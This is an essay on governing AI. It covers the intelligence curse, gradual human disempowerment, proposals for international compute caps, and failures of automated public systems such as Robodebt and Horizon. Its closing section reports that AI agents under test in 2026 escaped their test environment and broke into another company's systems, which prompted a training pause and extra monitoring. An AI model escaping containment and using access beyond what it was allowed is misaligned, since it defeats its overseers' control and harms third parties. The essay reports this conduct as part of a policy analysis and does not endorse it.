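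Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, or buyers turn to other fuels, so the rulers of an oil state have a long-term reason to develop other industries. AI would keep improving, so rulers who relied on it would lack that reason. An oil state also still needs people to run its ministries and police its streets, and AI and robots might do that work too. Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If company taxes in rich countries rose towards those levels, they would see this as a sign that the curse had begun.

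The evidence on oil is less settled than the comparison requires. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), a research review, notes that a handful of studies conclude the curse is illusory, and that researchers know little about which policies might help. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that its political effects may appear only in certain places or periods, such as the years after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove much.

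Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on a better comparison, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and in each, one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear revolt. Dependence on oil therefore doesn't determine how a state treats its people. Drago and Laine accept this, but expect that AI-powered surveillance and drones would leave rulers with much less to fear.

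Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine. It has put its oil money into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service that Norway had before it found oil, and they cite a study in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm that oil did to democracy elsewhere. Many of the countries likely to adopt advanced AI early are also established democracies. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago wrote that in healthy democracies "the ballot box could beat the intelligence curse", though he thought governments were unprepared. But if oil supplies 30% of Norway's public revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people who work. Norway's success in managing a windfall therefore doesn't show that democracy would survive if the state stopped needing its citizens.

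The comparison also assumes that a few companies and governments will control AI, as a few control an oilfield. They may not, because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy of an openly released model, whereas an oilfield stays in one place. If many firms offered similar systems, competition would push prices down, and more of the benefit would go to users. Workers could still lose their jobs, but a ruling group would have no single stream of income to seize.

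### Three ways to change the regime

A government that accepted these arguments could try to restore the need for human work by taking AI out of parts of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting how independently AI may act in some fields, and restricting AI ownership of assets and AI trading in markets. One such rule would be ordinary regulation, but rules covering finance, law, administration and policing together would amount to a change of regime. Employers would need people again, so people would earn wages and pay taxes, and officials could again refuse an order.

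Such a policy would mean giving up the benefits of AI, and both companies and countries would be tempted to cheat. The more money a restriction costs a company, the more the company gains by only pretending to comply. If only some countries gave up the benefits of AI, the strongest economies could be those whose citizens had lost the most control. For these reasons Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly "stopgaps", though these may still be useful steps towards something more durable. Reserving jobs for people would also not be enough if nobody paid for them. Drago and Laine point out that parents may always want human teachers, but that a state with no use for educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

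The second approach would leave AI in place but change who owns it and who receives its income. A tax on AI profits, which Kulveit and colleagues favour, would leave the companies in private hands. A larger change would put the companies or their shares into a public fund like Norway's, or give every citizen a stake. People would then have an income that didn't depend on demand for their work and, as owners, might have some control over what the companies did.

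Current owners would resist, and governments would worry about investment moving abroad. Promises to share the gains may not last. Drago and Laine noted in 2025 that OpenAI had originally set itself up to distribute profits above a certain level to the world, but was changing its structure to remove that limit. Owning assets may also protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who observes that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A state-controlled fund would create the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Individual shares would avoid some of this, but poor families might have to sell theirs, and within a generation a few people could own most of the companies again.

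The third approach is to move the decision about whether to build more powerful AI from companies and national governments to an international body. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such an arrangement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their agreement would stop work towards superintelligence until it could go ahead safely, while letting people keep today's safe applications. It would cap the computation a developer may use to train a model. Because governments don't trust one another to obey the cap, the parties would track AI chips and check how they were used. The agreement would also ban research that advanced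 towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect.

An agreement like this needs some organisation to count chips, inspect data centres and rule on violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several related proposals, including an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and a "pause button" that would work through computation caps, chip registries and licences. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. All of them would take one important decision away from national governments but leave the rest of their powers in place. The change would therefore be a transformation in how the world governs AI, but could be an adjustment for each participating state.

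The obstacles are political and technical. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the international proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. A fixed cap on computation would also become too lenient if researchers learned to build equally capable models with less of it.

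A halt would address only part of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They think people could lose control as organisations use AI more, even without any single leap in its abilities. If existing systems can replace a great deal of human work, an agreement that preserves access to them would let that replacement continue. A halt would mainly help against gradual disempowerment by gaining time for other measures.

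### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues say little about people fighting back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) considers this a serious gap in their work and in a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, with each loss of influence leading to the next. Real societies also have negative feedback, in which a harmful change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it.

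English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the machine-breakers did. Fear of AI could also set off a political movement strong enough to redirect its development long before the feared systems existed, just as customers' fear that a sound bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail. Jedlička calls such a political break a "social singularity". He also doubts that AI would weaken people everywhere in the same way, since the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each lead to a different outcome from the American one.

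The critique makes a smooth worldwide slide into powerlessness look much less likely, but Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that a government may come out stronger after crushing a revolt. He also expects that people who earn their living from AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. He accepts that disempowerment remains possible, and even that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

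A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right about work, people have the most power to resist early on, when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička's point about anticipation offers some hope, since people who act on their fears can act early. But a mass movement might not stop at adjustment. It could bring down a government or close an industry, which would be an unplanned change of regime. The critique is therefore a better argument against the idea that decline is inevitable than against the idea that a change of regime is needed.

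### The dangers of redesign

Popper's warning against changing many things at once applies fully to plans of this size. A worldwide authority's errors would be especially hard to spot. When one country regulates badly, its citizens can see another doing better, but they couldn't if every country followed the same rule.

Large changes can also concentrate power. An international authority able to stop AI development would have to know where the world's advanced chips were and be able to act against anyone who misused them. A public fund that paid everyone's income would give whoever ran it power over every voter. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of the intelligence curse argument warned that perfect coordination between the American and Chinese governments might produce "a dual oligarchy" that ruled everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning supports the worry, because if institutions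 serve people only while those people are needed, that should be true of new institutions as well as existing ones.

Defenders of regime change can reply that keeping present institutions is no safer. If AI takes over most work, society will go through an enormous redesign anyway, one that nobody chose and nobody can easily stop. This reply will persuade only people who already accept most of the argument about disempowerment. Anyone who expects AI to spread slowly and leave people in charge will still see keeping present institutions as the cautious choice.

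They can also reply that a change of regime doesn't have to be total. Scher and colleagues would restrict the most dangerous development and leave current uses alone. A government could build a public fund over decades, starting with a small share in each company, and learn from its mistakes. Drago and Laine want to avoid central control altogether. They would encourage AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, spread control of it widely, and bring public institutions closer to the people they serve.

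These more modest designs answer much of the objection, but not all of it for a halting authority. Without a time limit, the authority could outlive its usefulness and itself become a lock-in. Its founders could require member states to renew it every five years, but then a single powerful member could threaten to let it lapse whenever the rules became inconvenient.

### Necessary, feasible and better

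People who argue for a change of regime often fail to separate three claims: that it is necessary, that it is feasible, and that it would make things better. Each needs its own evidence. A long record of slow and timid regulators, for instance, is some evidence that present institutions can't cope, but not that governments could agree on an international authority or that its inspectors would be bolder.

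The claim that some mistakes require a change of regime depends on AI replacing most human work, on votes and courts losing their force as a result, and on resistance failing. None of these is certain, and the best historical evidence, from oil states, is mixed. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to cases like the tax office that has no human-staffed process to return to.

It looks doubtful that a change of regime is feasible at present. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If their argument is right, a change of regime is harder still, because the interests that could defeat a modest rule about loans would fight much harder against nationalising the banks' AI. As those interests become more dominant, a society needs a change of regime more but is less able to bring one about. Kulveit and colleagues think people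 can still intervene now, but that would mean starting before anyone had proven that a change of regime was necessary.

Even a necessary and feasible change of regime might turn out badly. The governments of Oman and Equatorial Guinea controlled similar incomes from their countries' resources, but only Oman's used much of the money to keep children alive. If income from AI went to the state instead of shareholders, citizens would still need some way to make sure it was spent on them.

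## The view that both capacities have to be built together

Repairs can leave the cause of a harm in place, and a change of regime can fail or put power in worse hands. Some resilience researchers conclude that a society needs to be able to adapt and transform at the same time. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond Iran* (2026) summarises their argument that people who only adapt get better at coping with crises without dealing with the causes, while people who only try to transform a system cause disruption and provoke resistance, especially if the system is already under stress. These researchers mostly study climate change, war, pandemics and the links between them, and AI is a small part of their work.

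### Large changes in small places

The two capacities might support each other across scales. Folke and colleagues argue that small transformations can make larger systems more resilient, and that small systems draw on the resilience of larger ones while they change. A community reinventing its economy can use money and knowledge from outside, and if it fails, the country around it can help it recover.

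They did not discuss AI, but their reasoning also applies to some public services. Suppose one region of a country has let an AI system decide most claims for benefits and now wants to stop. It simplifies the rules until caseworkers can apply them unaided, and reorganises its offices around those caseworkers. The benefits service has become a different kind of system, while the region's courts, taxes and elections carry on as before. If the reform goes badly, the national government can lend staff and keep the payments going. If it goes well, other regions can copy it, and everyone can compare the caseworkers' decisions with the AI system's. A fault in the software would also no longer stop payments across the whole country at once.

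This works only if the wider system allows the region to act differently. A single national contract or a tax code written for software could make leaving impossible. Neighbours can also weaken a local change. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, adopted a similar ban in 2020. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that police in both cities had asked forces in nearby towns to run searches for them.

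Local change is also a poor remedy for harms that spread through competition. A region that made its banks pay people to review loans could lose business to its neighbours, a risk that benefits offices do not face because they do not compete for customers. Reorganising a city's administration also cannot protect the city from a dangerous AI model built elsewhere. The argument from scale is therefore strongest for public services, and much weaker for competitive industries and dangers that cross borders.

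### Gradual change that ends in a new system

A transformation can also be spread over time. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), the political scientists Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued that a series of gradual changes can produce a new system without a war or other great shock. Many scholars had previously thought that institutions stay much the same until such a shock remakes them.

Thelen's *How Institutions Evolve* (2004) traces a well-known case, German apprenticeships. A law of 1897 gave artisans' chambers authority over training, partly because conservatives hoped to strengthen small craftsmen against the socialist labour movement. Over the following century, large manufacturers and then trade unions gained a part in the training system. The system became a foundation of cooperation between unions and employers, which its founders had not intended.

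In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Thelen describe four forms of gradual change. They did not write about AI, but each form has a counterpart in how governments deal with AI.

Layering means adding new rules or bodies to existing ones. In 2023, for example, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. The institute started without legal powers, and every existing regulator stayed in place. But if those regulators came to rely on its tests, its judgements could eventually matter more than theirs.

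Drift happens when changing circumstances alter what rules do, though the rules stay the same. European data protection law limits when machines can make important decisions about people without human involvement. If the officials who approve a machine's decisions lose the skill to question them, the law will protect people less, even though its text hasn't changed.

In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. In 2023, the Biden administration used the act in an executive order to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a government can undo a conversion as quickly as it made one.

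In displacement, new rules or bodies replace old ones. A modest example would be the planned British watchdog for police biometrics, which is to take over the work of several older offices.

Mahoney and Thelen think the form a change takes depends largely on whether defenders of the existing rules can veto it and on how much freedom people have in interpreting and enforcing those rules. Strong vetoes usually rule out displacement and conversion. They leave room for layering where the rules are strict and for drift where they are loose. For instance, if AI companies could block any bill that replaced the current regulators, reformers might still add a testing body. But the companies could also block updates to the old rules, which would then protect people less and less as AI changed.

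A society therefore does not always have to choose between repairs and a change of regime at the outset, since enough repairs may amount to one. But gradual change can lead somewhere nobody wants. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen through drift alone, without any legislature voting for it. Officials who compare each step only with the one before, as Lindblom recommended, might not notice where the steps were heading. To steer gradual change, somebody has to be able to imagine a different arrangement and judge whether each reform brings it closer.

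### AI as one of fourteen traps

Researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre have studied harmful gradual change. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) identifies 14 "Anthropocene traps", named after the period in which human activity has come to shape the whole planet. A trap begins as something useful that people come to depend on. By the time the harm is clear, they find it very hard to give it up.

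They divide this process into four phases. In the first, initiation, someone introduces an innovation. In the second, scaling, it spreads around the world and people organise their lives and institutions around it. In the third, masking, distance and complexity hide the early signs of harm. In the fourth, trapping, some mechanism makes it extremely difficult to change course. Antibiotics went through all four. Doctors and farmers adopted them widely and came to take them for granted, while resistant microbes spread between countries faster than monitoring could follow. Health systems cannot work without antibiotics, but now face microbes that resist many drugs.

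One of the 14 traps is "technological autonomy", the danger that reliance on automation will backfire if automated systems stop matching human needs. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues used AI and robotics as its indicators, placed it between the second and third phases, and judged that it was growing. On this rating, automation was spreading fast and some of its harms might already be hidden, but it had not yet locked societies in. They rated 12 of the other traps, including climate change and short-termism, as more advanced. They also judged that technological autonomy makes eight other traps worse, a number matched only by international division, short-termism and overconsumption.

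This rating is an informed opinion. Ten of the paper's authors proposed the traps, a larger group discussed them in workshops, and three authors assessed each trap using data, published research and their own judgement. They call the result a "first step". The evidence that technological autonomy was growing was rising investment and new products, such as generative AI and self-driving cars, which shows that the technology was spreading but not that it was doing harm. The rating also dates from 2023, and AI has spread a good deal since then, so the trap may be further along now.

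They expect this trap to close because people cannot uninvent a technology. The knowledge of how to build AI is permanent, but that does not make every use of AI permanent. A tax office can stop using a system that people still know how to build, provided it has staff who can do the work.

They also usefully correct the picture of basins and thresholds, arguing that many of these traps are better understood as paths than as fixed states, because the system keeps changing while people are caught in it. Similarly, an office that depends on AI may get further from a workable alternative each year, as its software takes on more tasks and experienced staff retire. A plan for returning to human work could be out of date before anyone carried it out.

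### Can known capacities deal with the traps?

Three years later, some of the same researchers asked whether societies have what they need to avoid or escape such traps. In *Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues (2026) took 23 capacities from earlier resilience research. They use "polycrisis" to mean several global crises that make one another worse.

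Fourteen of the capacities are adaptive, including learning from crises, remembering how people got through earlier ones, and creating institutions of the right size for a problem. The other nine are transformative and follow the stages of a deliberate change. People first work out what is wrong, imagine alternatives and gather support. They then select innovations, learn from trying them and spread the ones that work. Finally, they make the new arrangement routine, connect it with others at different scales and defend it.

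Pairing every capacity with every trap gave 322 combinations. Two authors coded each one, deciding whether the trap could undermine the capacity and whether the capacity could help with the trap. A third checked their codes, and the three settled disagreements by discussion. They also coded whether each capacity could help prevent traps in general.

| | Adaptive capacities | Transformative capacities |
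|---|---|---|
| Number studied | 14 | 9 |
| Could be undermined by at least one trap | 9 | 9 |
| Could help prevent traps in general | 4 | 6 |

On these figures, the capacities for transformation are more useful for preventing traps but also more vulnerable. In about 70% of the threats, the trap could weaken the capacity and the capacity could also hold back the trap. For example, misinformation makes it harder for people to learn from their attempts at change, but learning from those attempts also makes people harder to mislead. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues compare this to a struggle in which each side evolves in response to the other.

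On average, 3.3 of the 23 capacities addressed each trap, but only one addressed technological autonomy, a discouraging result for AI. Only overshoot, humanity's excessive use of the Earth's resources, had fewer, with none addressing it directly.

Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, an online guide to this research, identifies one of the two capacities as selecting innovations. This means deciding collectively which innovations deserve serious investment and which would make a trap worse if they spread. A health ministry could do this by paying for software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis but not for software that makes the diagnosis for them. Drago and Laine's proposal to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them relies on the same capacity.

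Selecting innovations counts as transformative here because it is one stage in creating a new system. But governments routinely choose which technologies to fund without changing their basic arrangement, so this finding does not show that AI requires a change of regime. It does suggest that acting early matters. A ministry can decline to fund a diagnostic system before hospitals adopt it, but once they depend on it, refusing to pay could close wards. Globaia also lists selecting innovations among the capacities that the pursuit of economic growth can weaken. This is plausible for AI, since a government anxious for growth may back whatever cuts costs fastest.

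### How much the count can bear

The finding of a single capacity depends partly on the researchers' decision to count a link only if a capacity acted directly on a trap. If a hospital studied its past failures with AI and then bought a better system, the learning would have helped only by improving the selection, so it might not count as a separate defence. Globaia lists three more capacities whose effect on technological autonomy is ambiguous: making sense of what is wrong, imagining alternative futures, and combining different kinds of knowledge. People could use AI for all three, and it could help or mislead them.

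The same rule may also hide some of the danger. In Globaia's version of the results, technological autonomy does not clearly undermine any of the 23 capacities. This is hard to reconcile with the tax office whose staff forget how to assess a return, because practical know-how inside institutions is one of the adaptive capacities. Technological autonomy could also do indirect harm by making other traps worse. If AI increases misinformation, and misinformation makes learning harder, then AI weakens a society's ability to correct itself, even though the table records no direct link between AI and that ability.

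The coding has broader limits too. One of the three people who did it, Peter Søgaard Jørgensen, had also led the study that proposed the traps, and all three were estimating what could happen, not measuring what had happened. They coded each influence as yes or no, so a slight influence counts the same as a decisive one. An earlier version of the study, *Navigating the polycrisis*, gave the number of threatened capacities as 17 and the published version gives 18, so at least one judgement seems to have changed. Such changes are normal in this kind of research, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the totals.

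Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the capacities come from small and medium-sized case studies. A fishing community learning from a bad season has something in common with a government learning from a failed AI system, but the community can watch its own fish stocks, while the government may depend on a foreign company for information about a product that changes every few months. The Stockholm Resilience Centre says it is still uncertain whether the known capacities are enough for complex technologies that develop this quickly.

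### Whether the capacities conflict

Building both capacities makes less sense if one undermines the other. Walker and colleagues expected some tension between keeping a current system resilient and preparing to replace it. A small example of this tension with AI is the British police's reissued guidance, which made a biased algorithm easier to tolerate.

A study of Australian farmers provides evidence that people's ties to a system can make it harder for them to transform. In *Transformational capacity and the influence of place and identity* (2012), Marshall, Park and colleagues surveyed 88% of Queensland's peanut farmers while the industry was considering major changes because of the expected effects of climate change. Farmers who were more strongly attached to their place and occupation tended to have a lower capacity for transformation. Marshall and colleagues suggest that such attachments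 may help people adapt to small changes but act as a barrier to large ones.

This is only indirect evidence of a conflict between the two capacities, because the correlation is between transformational capacity and attachment, not adaptive capacity. Marshall and colleagues based their measure of transformational capacity on existing research on adaptive capacity. It covered how people manage risk, how well they plan, learn and reorganise, how much financial and psychological flexibility they have, and whether they are willing to change. At least the first three would help a farmer make small changes as well as large ones.

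People's attachment to a way of working could make it either harder or easier to remove an AI system. A tax official who has built a career on supervising the system may resist any plan to remove it, while one who still thinks of herself as an assessor may be the first to volunteer when the office goes back to human work. A long period of successful adjustment would gradually shift people's loyalty to the AI system.

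Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues think the two kinds of capacity can complement each other because they mostly deal with different traps. Of the 22 links between transformative capacities and traps, 21 involved technological traps or global ones such as international division. Of the 24 links for adaptive capacities, 15 involved short-term thinking or people's distance from the consequences of their actions. Adaptive capacities may also protect transformative ones. For example, an institution that preserves the memory of past crises and looks ahead to future ones can help a society resist short-term thinking long enough to finish a large reform.

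These figures support building both capacities more strongly for global crises as a whole than for AI. Only three of the adaptive links concerned technology traps, compared with 11 of the transformative links, and none concerned technological autonomy. For AI, the argument for adaptive capacity has to be that it keeps services running, and keeps people able to run them, during a larger change. That is reasonable, but it does not come from the coding.

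Whether the capacities conflict probably depends on how a society builds them. For example, training tax officials to assess difficult returns by hand helps them catch the AI system's mistakes and would also help them replace it. If they learn only to process its decisions faster, the current arrangement improves but becomes harder to leave.

### When there is not enough money for both

Someone might object that "build both" doesn't settle how to divide limited resources. Suppose a tax authority can afford 50 more employees. It could hire 50 auditors to check its AI system's decisions, or 50 assessors to keep handling some returns without AI. If it hires 25 of each, it may have too few auditors to find the errors and too few assessors to take over in an emergency. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues do not compare what different capacities cost or how much good each would do, so their results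 could not help the authority choose.

Sometimes the same staff can provide both capacities, so the choice between them is less stark. The authority could hire 50 people who spend part of the week assessing returns by hand and the rest checking the AI system. Their own casework would keep them good at spotting its mistakes. But this works only where both tasks require the same skills. An auditor of bank software cannot simply take over as a loan officer, and neither could design a new banking system.

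Different organisations can also divide the work. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the capacities are spread among different people and groups, at different places and times. For example, while the tax authority repaired its software, a university could design a simpler tax and a small region could try it. Someone would still have to pay for the experiment, and the region would need permission to depart from national law.

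When resources are scarce, governments are also likely to favour adjustment. A faulty AI system harms people now, whereas an alternative to it may never be needed, so ministers under pressure will usually pay for the repair. The Stockholm Resilience Centre warns that during a long series of crises, societies may have to keep adapting just to preserve their ability to act. A government that promised to build both capacities could easily end up with an active repair programme and an unfunded plan for larger change.

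A government could guard against this by setting aside a fixed share of its budget for a change of regime before the next crisis. But the right share depends on how likely adjustment is to fail and how much harder the change becomes with each year of delay, and the advice to build both capacities does not help a government estimate either.

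## How existing institutions have corrected automated systems so far

Past cases are a starting point for estimating how likely adjustment is to fail. Three well-documented ones come from Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, where public bodies relied on automated systems and wrongly accused thousands of people of owing or stealing money. None involved advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt used simple arithmetic, Britain's Horizon was faulty accounting software, and the Dutch tax authority used a fairly basic statistical model to choose whose childcare benefits to check.

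Four questions apply to each of these cases and to the 2026 incidents with AI agents: whether anyone noticed the error, stopped the activity, repaired the harm, and changed the rule that had allowed it. The answer can be yes to some and no to others. British police chiefs noticed the bias in their face search and changed the rule, then changed it back a month later.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to search tax records for people it had overpaid in welfare. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures. The system divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while she had no income. The system would record her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight,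 including those when she had truthfully reported no income, and she would get a debt notice. To contest it, she might have to find payslips that were several years old.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not comply with the law. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals began ruling that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and kept sending notices. The correction came through lawyers outside the government, with legal aid lawyers taking test cases to the Federal Court and a law firm filing a class action. In November 2019 the government conceded that such debts were unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone.

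Australia's Robodebt scheme had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). In the 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. A new government then set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Its main finding, which Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, was that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

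Evidence from the inquiry led the claimants to reopen the case. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Anti-corruption investigators later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the others. Canberra Daily reported that all the investigations arising from the inquiry had ended.

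The agency that ran Robodebt still pays Australia's benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all, though many only in principle. Parliament replaced the appeals tribunal in 2024, but mainly because of a dispute over political appointments to it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and reclaimed them if a parent turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it scored applications with a model that learned from past cases, and officials examined the highest-scoring applications. For more than two years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority later judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

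Much of the harm, however, came from the rules that officials applied after opening a case. Parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years. A perfectly fair model would have spread these demands more evenly, but they would have been just as unreasonable.

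By 2014 a lawyer for parents in Eindhoven was contesting the authority's decisions. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation. One of the authority's legal advisers reached a similar conclusion in a memo that year, but her superiors set it aside. The affair became a national scandal only because journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing for documents. In 2019 the responsible minister admitted that the authority had wronged parents. In October of that year the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law.

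A parliamentary committee described the affair in December 2020 as an "unprecedented injustice", and the whole cabinet resigned a month later. The resignation fell short of a change of regime, since an election was only two months away, the ministers stayed on as caretakers, and the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government. The lasting changes were smaller. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, and the finance ministry separated the benefits office from the tax administration.

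A more ambitious plan would pay most of the money directly to childcare providers, so parents would no longer receive large advances that the state might reclaim. This plan comes closest to transforming the benefits system, and successive governments have postponed it.

Compensation has been slow too. The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, and nearly 70,000 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, but many were still waiting to be compensated for losses above the basic sum.

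### Horizon

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, a Fujitsu system that kept its branches' accounts. Errors in the software made money appear to be missing. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were liable under their contracts for shortfalls, and the Post Office could prosecute them itself. The same organisation therefore relied on the software, handled complaints about it and took the people who complained to court.

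Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and 236 went to prison. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make mistakes. He concluded that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Eastern Eye, *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*).

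Subpostmasters complained from 2000 onwards, and the magazine *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009. The Post Office stopped bringing these prosecutions between 2013 and 2015, after outside accountants had reported defects, but kept defending the system. More than 500 subpostmasters sued. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, they won a settlement of £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Days after the settlement, in December 2019, a judge ruled that the earlier versions of Horizon had been unreliable.

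Most of the convictions still stood in January 2024, when more than 10 million people watched a television drama about the affair. Within five months, Parliament passed a law to quash them. The judge's ruling had already been public for four years when the drama aired, so the drama's importance weakens the case for trusting existing institutions to act on evidence.

Compensation is well advanced but incomplete. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that claimants had received about £1,731 million by 30 September 2026, and that the schemes had settled 87% of claims. That money went to more than 14,000 claimants, far more than the number prosecuted, because many others had repaid money they did not owe or had lost their contracts.

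The Post Office compensation schemes also needed correcting. A parliamentary committee found that fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days, against a target of 30, and objected that there was no independent appeal (The Justice Gap, *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system*, 2026). In October the government announced new independent reviews for some claimants and set 31 July 2027 as the deadline for claims over convictions. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing when the committee reported.

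Nobody has yet faced trial for the Post Office Horizon scandal. Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* at the end of November 2026 that detectives had interviewed 12 of the suspects and that the inquiry had yet to publish its final report. The police do not expect to have their files ready for prosecutors before late 2027.

The Horizon software has outlasted the prosecutions. A later version was still running in branches when the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* appeared in July 2025, and the Post Office has only recently named the companies that will take over from Fujitsu. It could stop prosecuting people at once, but it could not drop Horizon without a replacement, because thousands of branches need an accounting system every day. English courts also still apply one of the rules behind the convictions, which presumes that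 a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The government began asking for views on changing this rule only in January 2025.

### Why the corrections took so long

In Australia and the Netherlands, about five years passed between the first warnings and the halt, and in Britain at least 13. The adjustment view's premise that errors get noticed held up better than its others. Somebody noticed early each time, and in Australia and the Netherlands lawyers on the agencies' own side pointed out the errors. But the people with the power to act had reasons not to. The Australian government had counted on the savings, Dutch politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud, and the Post Office was defending its reputation and its past prosecutions.

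Outsiders, most of them working for the victims or the press, forced the correction in all three countries. Courts and parliaments had the power to end the harm, but they needed someone to bring them a case and keep pursuing it. A society that relies on adjustment therefore also relies on legal aid, investigative journalism and stubborn individuals, none of which a regulator's budget covers.

In resilience theory's terms, all three states adapted. They paid compensation, amended rules and reorganised offices, but none replaced a major institution because of the scandal. These changes were enough to end the harm from Robodebt, because averaging had been added to a benefits system that could run without it. The Dutch advances and the Horizon software were part of how the services worked, and removing them has taken far longer.

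Delay caused terrible suffering, but it did not make these errors impossible to correct. Australia could stop averaging incomes as easily in 2019 as in 2016. A tax office that was losing its human assessors could not be sure that correcting an error later would be as easy.

### The training pauses of 2026

Errors with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, drew a much faster response in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend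 its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

Other research and work on customer products continued. Fortune (2026) reported that the new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. A company under heavy competition had some reason to avoid that increase.

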